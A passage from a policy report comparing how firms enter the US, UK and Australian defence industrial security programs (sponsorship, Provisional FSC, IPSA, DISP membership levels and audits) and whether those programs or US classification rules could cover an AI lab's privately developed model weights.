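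These duties also cover information that the permit holder develops itself. FindLaw's *Purpose*, the opening section of part 1016, applies the rules to Restricted Data "received or developed under an access permit". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, classification and marking of classified information* requires a permit holder to classify and mark the Restricted Data it generates. If the Tennessee start-up designed a better centrifuge, its drawings could therefore come under the same protection as those it had received from the department.

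The inference about voluntary membership is largely correct for these permits. A company can apply on its own initiative for commercial reasons, and it cannot store the data until the government has examined its premises. But the approval covers the places where the company handles Restricted Data, and the rules protect only that data. Part 1016 would not cover the start-up's customer list or commercial software, even if a rival government wanted them. A company with no use for nuclear data, which would include most AI labs, has no grounds for applying.

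### Whether anyone still uses the permits

When it revised part 1016, the Department of Energy (2017) described permit holders as "historically very few (e.g., between zero and five)". The permits therefore provide little evidence of how a voluntary scheme would cope with many applicants.

The department nearly put an expiry date on the rules in 2026. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered it to make many of its energy regulations lapse unless it chose to renew them. In May 2026, it issued a rule to do this for 28 parts of Title 10. It gave 21 parts one year and the other seven, including parts 725 and 1016, five years. It explained that those seven covered matters such as access to classified information and the protection of staff and nuclear facilities.

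Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, because of adverse public comments. One commenter objected that regulations could expire even if the department never held the consultations it had promised. An identical proposed rule was still pending when the law firm wrote, with no date for a decision.

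Both parts were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, as its *Applications* and *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* show, so a company could still fill in Form 378. The department's explanation for the five-year term suggests that it wanted to keep the permit system for now. The explanation included no count of current permit holders, and it is unclear whether there are any.

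## The United Kingdom: clearance requested by a contracting authority

"Suppliers cannot request FSC" (Facility Security Clearance), the UK Ministry of Defence states in its March 2024 policy. WiredGov's *List X Facility Security Clearance Guidance*, written when officials called the clearance List X, also requires a contracting authority to sponsor the firm.

A contracting authority is the body that wants the classified work done. Like an American sponsor, it has to make the request itself. The ministry recognises four kinds:

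- a UK government department or agency
- a supplier that already holds FSC and wants to subcontract classified work, if the government body behind the work agrees
- an overseas government that has a bilateral security agreement or arrangement with the UK
- an international organisation such as NATO.

For defence contracts, the ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) checks the firm and grants the clearance. Other departments accredit their own suppliers.

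The last two kinds of sponsor allow a firm to enter the British program without a British government customer. Suppose a company in Sheffield makes coatings that hide aircraft from radar. The Canadian air force wants to buy some, and the company has to keep the air force's CONFIDENTIAL specifications at its factory. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a list of notices to defence firms that the ministry last updated in June 2026, includes an industrial security arrangement with Canada. The Canadian government could therefore ask for the factory's clearance, and British officials could carry out the checks on Canada's behalf.

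ISAC's web page also lists contractors of overseas governments as possible sponsors. According to the page, though, the UK Ministry of Defence still requires a classified contract under which the firm must do the work or hold the information on its own premises. The Sheffield company therefore has more possible customers, but one of them must still have classified work for it.

### From first conversation to full clearance

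Suppose the British ministry wants the coating for a new drone. Before it invites bids, its officials can hold preliminary discussions with the company, which has no FSC. Any material above OFFICIAL stays at the government's site, and the officials sponsor any vetting the company's staff need to see it there. The officials should describe the security requirements as clearly as they can, so the company can work out what compliance would cost. They must make clear that they are promising nothing and may end the talks without explanation.

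The next stage is the invitation to tender, which asks chosen companies to bid. If the Sheffield company can write its bid without keeping classified material at the factory, the contracting authority can let it bid without FSC and warn it in the tender documents that it will need clearance before the award.

A bidder that has to keep material above OFFICIAL on its premises needs a Provisional FSC. ISAC asks outside organisations about the bidder, and may inspect its factory if the contracting authority wants it to. The inspection standard depends on how much risk the authority will accept for that tender. Meanwhile, the authority arranges vetting or basic screening for the employees who will work on the bid. Once the checks are complete, ISAC confirms the Provisional FSC and the authority can release the documents.

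A Provisional FSC lets a company enter the program while competing for a contract rather than on winning it, much as sponsorship before award does in the United States. The company still needs a sponsor, because ISAC starts work only after a contracting authority has picked the company as a prospective bidder and decided that bidders must hold classified material. The company therefore can't get a Provisional FSC first and use it to attract an invitation to bid.

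If the company wins the contract, it fills in a Government Industry Security Assurance form and ISAC begins the full process. An ISAC adviser reviews the site's physical security, management and procedures, and tells the company what to improve. Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory, also sponsors a site once an uncleared or provisionally cleared supplier wins a contract.

If ISAC refuses the FSC, the contracting authority decides whether to turn to another bidder or rerun the competition. National security may prevent ISAC from telling the company why it refused. A small firm that won on price and quality could therefore lose the contract without learning the reason.

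ISAC charges nothing for accreditation, but the company pays for any changes to its building, networks and administration. After the contract is signed, the adviser returns to brief the managers and reassess the risks, and may ask for more protection, such as new barriers or structural alterations, before classified work starts. ISAC then visits every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. At the end of the contract, if the company no longer needs to hold classified material, the contracting authority makes sure the company hands it over or destroys it. A company with no further classified work then no longer has a basis for its clearance.

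### Subcontractors and the limits of Provisional FSC

According to Defence Online, the ministry aims to spend £1.48 billion directly with small and medium-sized firms in 2026/27 and £4.5 billion with them through the supply chain. About three-quarters of the money would therefore reach them through larger contractors, so a small firm's likely sponsor for that work is another company.

A cleared company that wants to share SECRET work with an uncleared British company must follow the F1686 procedure, named after its application form. The current rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026), also known as ISN 2026/03. The two companies can hold preliminary talks as long as they discuss nothing at SECRET or above and make no commitment. Once the cleared company is satisfied that the uncleared one can do the work, it sends the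 form to the ministry's project team and a copy to ISAC, which starts the FSC process.

The form covers the newcomer's directors, their nationalities, and anyone who owns more than a fifth of its shares. Until the project team approves the application, the cleared company should request vetting for only the minimum number of the newcomer's employees, normally two.

A Provisional FSC is of little use at this stage. The cleared company must not release material at SECRET or above to a British subcontractor that holds only a Provisional FSC, although the ministry can send classified tender documents to a direct bidder that holds one. If the cleared company can't judge the subcontractor's ability without showing it SECRET material, the company has to consult the project team and ISAC.

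F1686 covers "collaboration" as well as subcontracting. Collaboration includes joint ventures and bidding teams in which one firm passes classified material to another without a subcontract between them. A firm can therefore be considered for clearance without selling anything to the ministry or to its partner. But the collaboration has to support a ministry programme, so at least one member of the group must be doing, or bidding for, defence work.

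### Industry Personnel Security Assurance

FSC covers a firm's premises, but many firms never keep SECRET material on their own premises and send staff to work with it elsewhere. Each of them needs national security vetting, the British form of personnel clearance, and the contracting authority usually sponsors them. Under Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), a firm can sponsor its own staff through an account on the government's vetting system.

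Under the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), a company applies to ISAC itself and doesn't need an FSC. It must already have a contract with the Ministry of Defence, a foreign equivalent, an international defence organisation such as NATO, or a subcontractor in the supply chain of the ministry or its foreign equivalent. It must also have at least 20 vetted people, or forecast that it will reach that number within three years of meeting the IPSA standards. ISAC looks more closely at companies that repeatedly forecast more vetted staff than they end up with.

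ISAC checks the entire board and asks the company for evidence that it manages its vetted staff properly. The company has to record why each person needs vetting, assess the risk of insider threats, and have a policy for spotting employees who behave suspiciously or might be vulnerable to coercion. It reports to ISAC every year and has a fuller assessment every three years. The government calls accreditation "a privilege and not a right" and allows no appeal. A company that ISAC turns down has to go through its contracting authority whenever it needs someone vetted.

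Being able to apply is therefore little help to an outsider. A company must already be doing defence work to hold IPSA, which gives it control over the vetting of its staff.

The IPSA conditions also fit awkwardly with the FSC rules. A firm seeking FSC must also go through IPSA unless it already has it. Read literally, the rules would require a newcomer to have a defence contract to get IPSA, IPSA to get FSC, and FSC to get the contract. A ten-person firm might never have 20 vetted employees. ISAC presumably makes allowances, because the 2021 policy accepts an application for FSC as a reason to seek IPSA. The drafting may reflect the scheme's first users, because officials planned to introduce IPSA first at Ministry of Defence contractors that already held FSC, according to the UK government's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021).

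The 2021 policy appears to be the latest published version, but some of it may be out of date. The Ministry of Defence has removed its IPSA notice from its list, describing it as "superseded by existing policy". The scheme itself continues, and in April 2026 ISAC was still offering to help companies obtain IPSA. At least one detail seems to have changed, since ISAC now sponsors any vetting needed for the manager who runs a company's IPSA arrangements. In 2021 the contracting authority was responsible for this.

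### Whether equal treatment helps small firms

When officials draw up a shortlist of bidders, they must not favour a firm that already has FSC over one that does not. The UK Ministry of Defence gives its reason as "To avoid legal challenge" and also links the policy to the principles of free trade. Presumably the ministry fears that an uncleared firm left off a shortlist could claim the competition was unfair.

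The law behind that fear has changed since the ministry last revised the policy. *DSPCR Chapter 12*, guidance on the older defence procurement regulations, notes that officials must not apply it to new procurements from 24 February 2025, when the Procurement Act 2023 came into effect. The ministry still listed its FSC notice in June 2026, so the rule against favouring cleared firms still seems to apply.

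The rule is a good answer to the complaint that a firm needs clearance before it can compete. In April 2026, an MP asked how long small firms wait on average for the security clearance needed to bid for and deliver a defence contract. Louise Sandher-Jones (2026), a junior defence minister, replied in *Defence: Small Businesses* that companies and individuals do not usually need clearance before starting to bid. If the work requires access to sensitive information, the ministry's project team starts the vetting.

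She gave no average, writing that vetting has no standard timeframe because it involves checks by several agencies. Her answer covered only the vetting of people and did not include the time needed to bring a site up to the FSC standard. That time could matter more to a small company deciding whether to hire staff for a contract it has just won.

Bidders treated equally on a shortlist still face unequal costs. The Sheffield company has to include the cost of new locks and secure networks in its price, while a cleared rival may have paid for them years ago. The Sheffield company also needs a board member responsible for security, a facility security controller, a personnel security controller and a cyber security officer. One employee can hold both controller posts, but in a company of thirty people these duties still take time away from other work.

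The ministry prefers to keep classified tender material at sites that already have FSC or other government approval, which may also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A company without an approved site has to borrow one or persuade officials to accept its own, even if officials choose sites only for their security.

The incentive to choose a cleared firm is stronger in subcontracting. A large contractor that picks a subcontractor with FSC only has to inform the project team and ISAC. If it picks one without FSC, it has to complete the F1686 form, obtain approval and wait for the site to be cleared. The ministry counts cleared suppliers among its contracting authorities, so the rule against preference may apply to them too. But that rule concerns shortlists for tenders, and a contractor that approaches a firm it knows may never draw up a shortlist.

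A newcomer can't look up which companies might sponsor it, either. The ministry treats the fact that a firm holds FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, to avoid drawing attention to sites with classified material. Firms may disclose their clearance only to government personnel and other FSC holders. A newcomer can guess that the largest weapons makers have clearance, but a cleared specialist two steps down the supply chain is harder to identify.

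None of this proves that clearance keeps small British firms out of defence, and there is less direct evidence for it than in the United States, where companies described the problem to MITRE in interviews. ADS, a trade body for aerospace, defence and security companies, reports that its smaller members struggle with slow procurement, hard-to-find opportunities, fragmented entry routes and compliance requirements, but it does not single out FSC. Many small firms may have more trouble finding the right contract than getting cleared for it.

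### Reforms since 2025

The government has concentrated on those wider obstacles. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025), it promised a new office to help small firms, an action plan and a simpler commercial pathway. It also promised to raise annual spending with these firms by £2.5 billion by May 2028, to about 50% above the 2023/24 level.

The office opened in January 2026. In the Ministry of Defence's *Red tape to be slashed as MOD launches new team*, the minister responsible, Luke Pollard, said small businesses had found defence procurement "too slow, too complex and too hard to navigate". The ministry chose 30 small firms for initial support. According to techUK's *Response to the publication of the Ministry of Defence's SME Action Plan* (2026), the action plan was due in autumn 2025 but came out in July 2026, leaving 22 months to meet the spending target.

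Defence Online reports that under the plan the ministry will simplify its entry points, cut unnecessary paperwork from bidding and monitor each part of the department against spending targets. The outlet's summary includes no change to FSC. ADS welcomed the plan but found little detail on how the ministry would deliver it. It also warned that new routes could add to the clutter they are meant to reduce.

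The sponsorship rule has not changed and was still on ISAC's page in April 2026. When the ministry reissued its F1686 notice that month, the change it announced was the removal of Sweden from a list of countries with special requirements. Mondaq's legal commentary *Legal Considerations For Businesses Entering The Defence Sector* advises newcomers not to assume that the ministry will relax its procurement requirements because of the plan.

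The reforms could still bring more firms into the program indirectly. If project teams and large contractors place more classified work with small companies, they will have to sponsor more of those companies. The new office, which the Ministry of Defence describes as a "single front door" for small firms, might also help a company find the project team that needs its product. Neither change would help a company that wants its security assessed but has no interest in defence work.

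### Security advice without a sponsor

A British company without a sponsor, such as a London AI lab with no classified work, can still get official security advice. ISAC publishes its Industry Security Notices on GOV.UK for firms with and without FSC. They cover topics such as updating software, working remotely and protecting portable devices. But ISAC writes them to protect government information at OFFICIAL, so a company that wants to protect its own trade secrets has to work out which parts apply.

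The IPSA standards are public too. The UK government modelled them on advice from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which the National Protective Security Authority has since replaced. A company could use them to set up its own insider risk reviews and decide who should have access to its most valuable files. But ISAC would not assess the results, and the company couldn't get its staff vetted without a sponsor.

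Companies can go beyond advice and get certified. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic defences against hackers, and it doesn't require a defence contract. Chapman (2026), in *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification*, reports that the government has set up a £2.4 million fund to make it cheaper for small firms. A more specialised scheme, Defence Cyber Certification, began in May 2025. It certifies firms against the cyber standard in the Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026), a notice for suppliers on the ministry's contracts and their subcontractors.

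These certificates cover much less than FSC. A company could earn Cyber Essentials without anyone checking who controls its board or whether a burglar could steal its servers. For FSC, ISAC examines ownership, staff, buildings and networks together, and can withhold clearance until the company fixes any problems.

FSC holders also get more help. They can read detailed guidance on the ISAC Vault, a restricted website for FSC and IPSA firms, and their security staff must attend ISAC's briefings. They have contractual security duties and can lose their clearance for neglecting them, whereas an unsponsored company can read the public advice but doesn't have to follow it.

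## Australia: membership by application

Until April 2019, an Australian firm needed a contract with the Department of Defence before it could apply to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP). On 9 April 2019 the department opened the program to any Australian entity interested in working with it. Kuper reported in *Defence Industry Security Program to support response to security challenges* that businesses could now "self-nominate" without a contract. A firm would also hold a single membership instead of one for each contract, and existing members had 24 months to reapply.

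The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audited the program in 2021 and quoted the Minister for Defence Industry's reasons for the reform. The minister said it would help Australian businesses gain more from government defence spending and make the country more secure. Firms could make themselves "Defence-ready" by setting up the security practices they needed to tender for classified work. The main measurable goal in the department's March 2019 communication strategy was to increase membership. The strategy did not describe the program as a way of managing the department's security risks. Judging by how the department promoted it, the reform was mainly meant to bring more firms into the defence market.

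### From eligibility to admission

The Department of Defence sets out the entry rules in *Defence Industry Security Program*, a policy it reissued in January 2026 almost unchanged from the 2024 version. A hypothetical applicant is a twenty-person company in Adelaide whose software predicts when a ferry's engines will fail. The company has never done defence work but wants to sell the software to the navy.

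An applicant must be solvent and have an Australian Business Number or Australian Company Number. Companies based overseas cannot join, but Australian subsidiaries of foreign companies can. ANAO found that members included the local subsidiaries of Rheinmetall and Naval Group.

The company also has to name a chief security officer, who must be a director or senior executive with the power to direct resources to security. A security officer does the day-to-day work, and one person can hold both posts. Each officer must be an Australian citizen who can obtain at least a Baseline clearance, which covers access to information classified up to PROTECTED. The department sponsors these clearances, so the Adelaide company could have two of its people vetted without a contract, whereas under the American and British rules it would have to find a sponsor first.

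The applicant then submits a declaration of foreign ownership, control or influence. The Australian Department of Defence asks about foreign directors, shareholders, investments and sources of revenue, and about agreements with foreign persons. It passes its assessment to the officials who award contracts so they can manage the risk. Having some foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

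The cyber standard would probably take the Adelaide company longest to meet. The company must meet the Essential Eight, a set of defences recommended by Australia's signals intelligence agency, at the second maturity level. The defences include installing security updates promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, blocking unapproved programs and keeping backups. According to the Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2025), a brochure for applicants, this involves 107 separate controls. The controls apply to the systems a firm uses to correspond with Defence.

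The department has made this standard harder to meet. Until 15 November 2025, it assessed firms on only four of the eight defences, according to its page for the application portal. Its February 2025 guide, *Applying for DISP Membership*, also let applicants meet one of three foreign or international standards instead. The January 2026 policy accepts those standards only as partial evidence, so a company certified under one of them must still show how it meets each of the eight defences.

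The Adelaide company has 60 business days to submit its online application after starting it. It needs written policies on security risks, staff screening and insider threats, and registers of security incidents, overseas travel and contacts with foreigners. It also needs an email address that begins "DISP@", on a system hosted in Australia. The Department of Defence's *Before applying* page, as of September 2026, tells applicants to supply all the mandatory documents before they submit the form. Previously, the department asked for them after submission and sent reminders.

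Officials then check the documents, assess the company's cyber defences and foreign ties, and interview its security officers. They look for dealings with terrorist organisations or sanctioned regimes. They can also consider the company's reliance on international supply chains, its business with states whose interests conflict with Australia's, and anything else they think relevant.

If the company falls short, the department may put it through an "uplift" program, telling the company what to improve and waiting until it has done so. The department has also introduced conditional membership, which lets a firm join before it has finished its plan for meeting the cyber standard. A successful applicant gets a membership certificate. The department will refuse a firm that does not meet the criteria, and it can refuse one that does if it is concerned that membership would not be in Defence's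 interest or the national interest.

### Staying in and being removed

Membership has no expiry date. Every year the chief security officer signs a report stating that the firm still meets its obligations, and the firm's board or executive must see the report before it goes to the department. Between annual reports, the firm must report security incidents and any change that might affect its membership, such as a new owner or financial trouble. If it replaces one of its security officers, it must tell the department within 14 business days.

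The department checks some of these reports through desktop audits, which include a phone interview and a cyber questionnaire. It also runs "deep-dive audits", in which auditors visit the firm's sites and interview its security, personnel and IT staff. It chooses firms for both kinds of audit according to risk. Members must cooperate and carry out the auditors' recommendations by an agreed date.

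When a member breaks the rules, the department first tries to settle it informally. It can then demand specific fixes or extra reports, and after that it can downgrade, suspend or terminate the membership. A firm whose membership ends can no longer sponsor clearances, or receive or keep Defence's classified material, and its security officers lose the clearances that Defence sponsored. The department must give the firm a reasonable chance to reply in writing before it decides, and the firm can ask for a review afterwards. British firms that fail the personnel security scheme have no such appeal.

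The policy does not list the end of a contract, or the lack of one, as a reason for removal. If the Adelaide company failed to sell anything to the navy, it could apparently remain a member as long as it kept up its security and its reports. An American firm in that position would no longer meet the conditions for its clearance. The department could still decide that the membership was no longer in Defence's interest, but it would have to justify that decision. The ability to remain a member without a contract may matter more than the right to apply to anyone who wants long-term government oversight of a company.

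### How far "no contract needed" goes

Under the January 2026 policy, a company does "not require a contract with Defence" to become a member. But the same paragraph offers membership to businesses "looking to become a part of the Defence industry supply chain", rather than to every business.

The department's eligibility page is narrower still. It gives three ways for a firm without a contract to show the required business need:

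- a firm with a current Defence contract can have its contract manager notify DISP
- a firm about to sign a contract can get a letter of endorsement from the contract manager
- a subcontractor can get a letter from the firm "sponsoring" it.

The first makes little sense as advice for firms without a contract. More importantly, all three require someone else to confirm that there is a Defence job. A firm that could get one of these letters for classified work could probably also find a sponsor in the United States or Britain.

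The policy says that a firm without a contract that wants to enter the supply chain "should apply for Entry Level membership across all domains". The four domains are governance, personnel, physical security, and information and cyber security. A firm can hold a different level in each, but its governance level must match the highest of the other three. The policy does not require an Entry Level applicant to name a customer or a tender, so the proof required on the eligibility page seems to matter mostly for firms that want a higher level.

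Levels 1 to 3 correspond to PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and applicants must justify seeking them. The policy's example of a justification is work on highly classified programs. The 2025 brochure ties the choice of level to a firm's "current and/or likely Defence security obligations", so a firm close to winning a classified contract might be able to justify one of these levels. But the February 2025 guide warns that "holding a Defence contract alone is not sufficient justification", presumably because much Defence work is unclassified.

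The rules are strictest for computer networks. A new applicant can get only Entry level in the information and cyber domain unless Defence has already accredited its network or a current Defence contract explicitly requires a higher level. The 2025 guide gives the same instruction for premises. Applicants have the most room to argue in the personnel domain, where a bidder that expected to need cleared staff could try to justify a higher level before winning a contract.

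A firm with no Defence prospect can therefore expect Entry level at most. The policy is meant for applicants like the Adelaide company, which hopes to sell to the navy but has no tender in view. It does not provide for a company that only wants its own security assessed. Such a company might still get in by expressing a general interest in Defence work, but the department could refuse it.

Entry level covers work only up to OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and a firm at that level cannot sponsor clearances for its staff. An Australian firm without a contract can therefore join at roughly the level of work for which Britain requires no Facility Security Clearance. Above that level, the firm still submits its own application, but in practice it needs a Defence job to support the application.

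### When a firm must join

Firms must join DISP if they need classified material, handle weapons or guard Defence bases. A Defence contract can require membership for other work too, and officials must state in the tender documents whether a bidder needs to be a member and at what level. Firms must also join if they are in the "approved community" under a treaty that lets Australia and the United States exchange certain defence goods without export licences.

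The policy also mentions cases in which membership is a condition of a decision by the Foreign Investment Review Board, which examines foreign purchases of Australian companies and assets. So the government can connect DISP membership to an investment decision as well as to a purchase by Defence, though the policy doesn't explain when the board would impose this condition.

Firms with a foreign accreditation that Australia recognises under an agreement with another government are exempt. The other exemption, as worded on the department's website, is for firms that do classified work only in Defence facilities or on Defence networks. The department's policy requires both, so a contractor whose staff used Defence laptops at their own office might be exempt under the website's wording but not under the policy's.

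### What membership gives and costs

Many firms join mainly to sponsor clearances for their own staff. A firm needs Level 1 in the personnel domain to sponsor Baseline clearances. Level 2 adds Negative Vetting 1, the clearance for SECRET, and Level 3 adds Negative Vetting 2, for TOP SECRET. The firm's security officer needs at least Negative Vetting 1 to sponsor anyone, and cannot sponsor a clearance higher than their own. A very senior official must sponsor Positive Vetting, the highest clearance.

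Members at every level get security training, guidance and information about current threats. Membership doesn't guarantee contracts, but the Department of Defence says it gives members greater access to international ones and that foreign partners may recognise their clearances. With the department's permission, members can also use DISP branding, whereas American and British firms aren't allowed to advertise their clearances.

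The department charges no membership fee, but firms pay the costs of meeting the standards, which can include clearances, building work and accreditation for premises and networks. In August 2025 the department was offering small and medium-sized firms security grants of $10,000 to $100,000. At Entry level the Adelaide company would not need a secure room or a classified network, but it would have to bring its email and any other systems it used with Defence up to the cyber standard.

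### Queues and priority

The 2019 reform attracted many more applicants than the department could process. The department expected membership to grow from about 600 to 5,000 firms, but told the minister in November 2020 that it had not allocated resources to meet the demand. In 2019–20 it ran the program with 18 people and $1.2 million. By June 2021 it had received 1,267 applications since the reform and admitted 657 firms, while another 591 were waiting.

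The wait was long. The 219 firms that had been admitted by 18 January 2021 took an average of 198 days to get through, and one took 534. Over the next five months the average rose to around 11 months, which ANAO thought might be because the department was working through its oldest applications. ANAO's figures for January 2021 also show who got in:

| Applicant's position | Applications | Admitted | Share admitted |
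|---|---|---|---|
| Contract supporting a current Defence operation | 428 | 165 | 39% |
| Another Defence contract | 266 | 19 | 7% |
| Planning to tender, or negotiating | 113 | 14 | 12% |
| No Defence relationship and no immediate tender | 285 | 21 | 7% |

The last row is the best evidence that the program is open to outsiders. More than a quarter of the applicants had no connection with Defence, and the department admitted 21 of them, a success rate about the same as that of firms with ordinary contracts. However, the figures do not show what levels these firms obtained, and the department told ANAO that it had no effective way of prioritising applications in the period the figures cover. In January 2021 it began processing applications in the order of the table, which put firms without a Defence job last.

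More funding shortened the queue of applications for a while. The Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP* records that by 2021–22 the program had over 80 staff and a budget of $22.6 million. In December 2022 it had 1,268 members and about 30 new applicants a month. Officials told the parliamentary committee that they had largely cleared the backlog of new applications. They were processing most Entry level and Level 1 applications in under three months, and those for SECRET and above in six to 12 months.

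By July 2025 the application backlog had returned, which the Department of Defence blamed on high demand and a change in how it ran the program. The program had just over 1,400 members, not many more than in 2022, but the department expected it to have 2,000 by the end of the year. The September 2026 version of the page that reported these figures gives no membership number, so it is unclear whether the program reached 2,000. There was still a backlog then, although every application had an officer working on it.

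Firms with Defence work still come first. In September 2026 the department listed current contracts and subcontracts, tenders, support for the supply chain and government priorities as grounds for moving an application forward. In 2025 it also had a queue for urgent cases, which needed a senior Defence official's endorsement. The department told applicants to seek this through their contract manager or prime contractor. Urgent applications took around 90 days once an officer picked them up, while the brochure gave 90 to 180 days for applications in general. A firm without a contract can apply, but it has nobody inside Defence to speed up its application and may wait longest.

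### What auditors found

ANAO judged the department's handling of DISP requirements in its contracts "partially effective". In March 2021 the department had 16,503 active contracts worth $202.4 billion and didn't know which of them required the contractor to be a member. The shipbuilder Luerssen Australia became a member nearly three and a half years after signing a patrol vessel contract that required membership. An internal review in 2019 had found 13 cases of firms contracted for work at SECRET or above without being members. Nine of the contracts were still active, and the firms had been doing classified work for between 16 months and five and a half years.

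The department also did little to check on member firms. By March 2021 it had completed four deep-dive audits, none of which tested the firm's security controls. Only one of the four firms agreed to fix everything the auditors had identified. More than a third of the annual reports from firms admitted since the reform were overdue in January 2021. Between January and November 2020, members reported 294 security incidents, of which the department classed 172 as major. It investigated one and told ANAO that no other incident had met the threshold.

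This does not show that self-nominated firms are less secure. The worst failures involved firms that already had contracts and should have been members, and ANAO did not examine whether the department had admitted the right applicants. But open entry did weaken oversight, as it can when the same small office processes applications and supervises members. A review in July 2020 found that the department focused too much on processing applications and too little on checking existing members. The department later said it had not sent its security committee regular reports on its audits because applications took priority.

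Parliament's defence subcommittee reviewed the audit and published its findings in June 2023. In the Parliament of Australia's *Report Tabled* (2023), the subcommittee's chair, Julian Hill, said that national security required the department to enforce strict contractual obligations. At the hearings in late 2022, officials said they were now reviewing 500 firms a year in some depth and fully auditing another 20 to 30. The subcommittee welcomed the progress and noted the department had closed four of ANAO's six recommendations. It still called the number of firms that had done SECRET work without membership "disturbingly high", and doubted that the department could target its checks properly with so little data on which contracts required membership. Officials replied that the remaining gaps were mostly in contracts that predated the reform.

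The department was preparing its first removals of members that persistently broke the rules and expected them to begin in December 2022. A senior official told the subcommittee that the department would rather keep firms in the program because of the "bubble of protection" it gives them. That reluctance is understandable, since expelling a firm with poor security would also end the department's supervision of it. But it weakens the threat of expulsion, particularly for a firm with no contract to lose.

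### The three entry rules side by side

The table compares the American facility clearance, the British Facility Security Clearance and DISP membership on the four questions about entry.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start the process? | A government contracting activity or a cleared contractor. The firm cannot apply for itself. | A contracting authority: a British government body, a cleared supplier, an overseas government or an international organisation. The firm cannot apply for itself. | The firm itself. |
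| What need must someone show? | The firm needs classified access for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. This can arise before a contract is awarded. | The firm must hold material above OFFICIAL on its own site for a contract. A bidder that needs such material can get provisional clearance. | Entry level: an interest in joining the Defence supply chain, with no contract needed. Levels 1 to 3: a justification based on current or likely Defence work. |
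| What checks follow? | Legal status, integrity, foreign ownership and the clearance of key managers. Storing classified material needs separate approval. | Ownership, the board's nationality and residence, staff vetting, and the security of the site and its networks. | Registration, solvency, sanctions links, foreign ownership, cleared security officers and the cyber standard. Holding classified material needs accredited premises or networks. |
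| What ends the firm's status? | The agency may end it when the firm no longer needs access, or revoke it for failing to protect classified information. | The firm has no further need to hold classified material, or its security is poor. | The firm breaks its obligations, stops meeting the criteria or withdraws, or membership is no longer in Defence's or the national interest. The end of a contract is not a listed ground. |

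## What a clearance or membership protects, and whether that includes model weights

A lab could pass every check in these programs and still have model weights that their rules don't cover. The entry rules decide whether a firm may handle a government's secrets, and most of the duties that follow concern those secrets. The firm's own property benefits only if it counts as a government secret or happens to be stored under the same protections.

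### What the duties attach to

The American manual applies to classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. For example, if an engineer reads a SECRET specification and writes a design based on it, the design is a new classified document and the engineer must mark it as one. Under the eCFR text, a contractor must protect all classified information it possesses or has access to, on its own premises and at government sites.

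The form of model weights doesn't exclude them from the manual's rules either. The manual defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium, so a file containing hundreds of billions of numbers presumably qualifies. Coverage depends on whether an official has classified the contents, or could.

In Britain, a company's security duties cover the classified assets at the site that the Ministry of Defence has cleared. If a lab kept its model weights in the same secure room as classified drone designs, the locks would protect both equally. But the lab could move the weights to an ordinary office, where the ministry would have no classified assets to inspect.

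The Australian Department of Defence sets physical security requirements according to the classification of what a firm keeps at its facilities. The cyber standard applies even to members that hold nothing classified, but it covers only the corporate systems "used to correspond with Defence". A lab that emailed the department from its office network would have to bring that network up to standard, but could leave out a separate network used to train its models.

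Members must also meet an Australian standard for screening their workforce. The screening extends to uncleared staff and contractors who will have access to government resources, but a researcher who works only on the lab's commercial models may never have such access.

### Whether officials could classify privately developed weights

American officials classify most information under Executive Order 13526, Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which the manual still cited in July 2026. Officials can classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions:

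- the person classifying it has original classification authority
- the US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it
- it belongs to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods
- the official determines that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Frontier model weights could probably meet all of these conditions except government ownership or control. One category covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and another covers the capabilities of systems. An official could describe the damage from a theft if, for example, a hostile navy might use the stolen model to find flaws in American warships' software. But a lab that trains a model with its own money, for its own customers, owns and controls the weights.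 The order doesn't let officials classify information solely because its theft could do harm, however great.

"Control" is the vaguest word in the ownership condition. A government that had taken custody of the weights would presumably control them, but one that only regulated their sale would have a much weaker claim to control them. Obama also prohibited officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. The second prohibition might keep some of a lab's work on training methods from being classified.

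The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. A model trained on millions of public documents could arguably qualify as a compilation, but it would still have to meet the order's other standards, including government ownership or control, which is the main obstacle.

The manual sets a stricter test than the order for classifying information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. A contractor that thinks its discovery ought to be classified must protect it, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to an agency with an interest in the subject. The order gives the agency 30 days to decide. Under the manual, the information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received and also meets the test of government ownership or control.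 If a cleared lab found something alarming in its own research without using a classified source, the agency could not classify it under the manual's wording. The procedure is also limited to contractors, which by definition already have clearances.

Nuclear information is an exception. According to the manual, the Department of Energy may classify privately generated Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. If a lab's model produced a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the department might be able to classify the design. Treating all the model's weights as Restricted Data because it could produce such a design would extend that authority much further.

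American agencies also protect a large class of sensitive material called controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that the government, or a firm acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. It excludes information that a firm keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one. A lab's privately developed weights closely match this exclusion.

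Even if model weights counted as CUI, they would not get the industrial security program's full protection. Under the manual, compliance with CUI rules falls outside the program. DCSA can assess a contractor's handling of CUI during a security review only if a classified contract provides for it and DCSA has told the contractor what criteria it will use.

### Classified training data and government contracts

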